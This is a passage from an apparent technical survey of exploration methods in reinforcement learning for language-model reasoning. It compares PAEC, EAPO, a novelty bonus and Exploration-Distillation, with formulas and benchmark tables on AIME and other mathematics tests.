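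|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Once entropy under plain GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. The gain was larger for the larger model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Exploring at the right tokens

Raising the entropy of every token is wasteful because much of an answer is formatting and connecting phrases. It can also give probability to nonsense because the vocabulary is so large. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) encourages entropy mainly at tokens where the model is choosing between several plausible continuations, and adds a penalty if entropy at those tokens falls too far below its initial level.

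They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured how often the most common answer among several samples was correct. PAEC scored 41.6 on average over five benchmarks, compared with 35.5 for GRPO, 37.8 for the covariance methods and 38.7 for an adaptive entropy bonus. Individual answers were about equally accurate on average with PAEC (32.7) and the adaptive bonus (32.4), so PAEC's advantage was mostly that its samples agreed more consistently on the right answer.

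Another approach, often called the 80/20 method, updates the model only on its high-entropy tokens. Yeo and colleagues argue that this is right for correct answers and wrong for incorrect ones. To test the idea, they took existing answers and had a Qwen3 model rewrite them from a point where it had been either confident or uncertain:

| Original answer | Success when restarted at a confident point | Success when restarted at an uncertain point |
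|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Incorrect | 7.0% | 16.3% |

A correct answer that passed through a point where the model was uncertain was hard to repeat, so the model had more to gain from reinforcing it there. An incorrect answer was more likely to recover from such a point, so a penalty there could remove a useful alternative.

Their method, EAPO, therefore gives correct answers more credit at uncertain tokens and punishes incorrect answers more at confident ones. Let $A$ be the advantage of an answer and $h_t$ the entropy at token $t$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight on the token is

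$$w_t \propto e^{\kappa\,\text{sign}(A)\,h_t}$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the effect. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller base model's results were:

| Method | Average accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.7% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| 80/20 | 11.9% | 33.3% |
| EAPO | 20.2% | 53.3% |

EAPO improved both reliability and coverage here. The gains were smaller for a similarly sized model that had already had reasoning training. GRPO raised that model's average accuracy from 67.9% to 70.6%, and EAPO raised it to 73.5%.

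### A novelty bonus, and a separate model to explore

A novelty bonus goes further, rewarding a language model for answers unlike those it has already written. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, tested this in October 2026 with two Qwen3 models and Ministral-3-3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. They adapted random network distillation, measuring novelty from the language model's internal activations as it processes an answer. The reward was

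$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{novelty}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + r_{\text{length}}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 or −1, $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus, and $r_{\text{length}}$ is a penalty of at most 1 for answers close to the length limit. Only correct answers get the bonus, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. When they gave the bonus to every answer, training became unstable because the model could earn reward for new kinds of nonsense.

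Adding the bonus directly to DAPO made the model's answers more varied but slightly less accurate in mathematics than ordinary DAPO. It also lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge, logic and following instructions below those of the base model. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that the reward covers only a narrow part of what a language model knows. A model could forget most of Wikipedia and still get full marks for mathematics, so the reward would neither reflect this damage nor correct it. The drops were modest, but Punjwani and Goldblum suspect that larger training runs would cause more harm.

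Their solution, Exploration-Distillation, was to explore with a separate copy of the model, as Go-Explore separates finding good routes from learning a robust policy. One or more of these explorers train with the novelty bonus. A filter keeps an explorer's answer only if it is correct, ends within a length limit and contains no repetitive loops. It then selects the shortest remaining answer for each problem, up to 500 in total.

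A second copy of the original model, the student, learns to imitate these answers. It then trains with DAPO and is rewarded for correct answers but not for novelty. The student never receives the explorer's parameters, so it can learn from the explorer's discoveries without inheriting the damage. The process can repeat, with each round starting from the latest student.

The reinforcement learning budget was 300 updates, the same as for ordinary DAPO. The explorers used 200 of them and the student 100. The table shows average pass@k over five mathematics benchmarks:

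| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@64 | Ministral-3-3B, pass@1 | Ministral-3-3B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.4 | 73.8 | 28.0 | 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 | 29.6 | 60.1 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 | 74.4 | 29.2 | 59.2 |
| DAPO, four times as many updates | 47.3 | 76.2 | 30.9 | 62.4 |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.9 | 77.8 | 32.2 | 64.6 |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.8 | 83.0 | 34.8 | 72.6 |

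The ranking was the same for Qwen3-4B. The student also kept its general abilities. For all three models, its lead over the starting model was larger at 64 attempts than at one, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

The method needed both the filter and the student's own reinforcement learning to beat DAPO on the 2024 AIME. Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.05% with DAPO and 52.76% with the full method. It scored 49.79% when it imitated unfiltered answers before reinforcement learning, and 49.84% when it imitated filtered answers without reinforcement learning afterwards. Two versions with other measures of novelty also beat DAPO, with average scores at most 1.6 points below the version with random network distillation.

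Too much novelty still hurt the student. With $\lambda$ = 2, Qwen3-1.7B's explorer produced about 24 different final answers per problem on the 2024 AIME, while its student produced about 8 and the starting model produced 9. In a single round, performance was roughly best at $\lambda$ = 0.5. Over several rounds, gradually reducing $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 0.25 worked better than keeping it at 0.5.

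Token entropy was a poor measure of variety in these experiments. A model can reword the same solution in many ways, which raises entropy without helping it solve more problems. Ordinary DAPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's token entropy from 0.237 to 0.251, and training four times as long raised it to 0.265. But a measure of how many distinct mathematical approaches the model used fell from 0.100 to 0.096 and then 0.091. With several rounds of separate explorers, token entropy rose to 0.391 and the variety of approaches to 0.143.

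The explorers in the reported comparisons had novelty weights from 0.25 to 2, so some of the improvement may come from imitating short, correct answers rather than from novelty. The Qwen3 starting models had already learned from larger models trained with reinforcement learning, so they were not base models in the usual sense. The comparison also stops at 64 attempts, while some base models in other studies took the lead only after more attempts.
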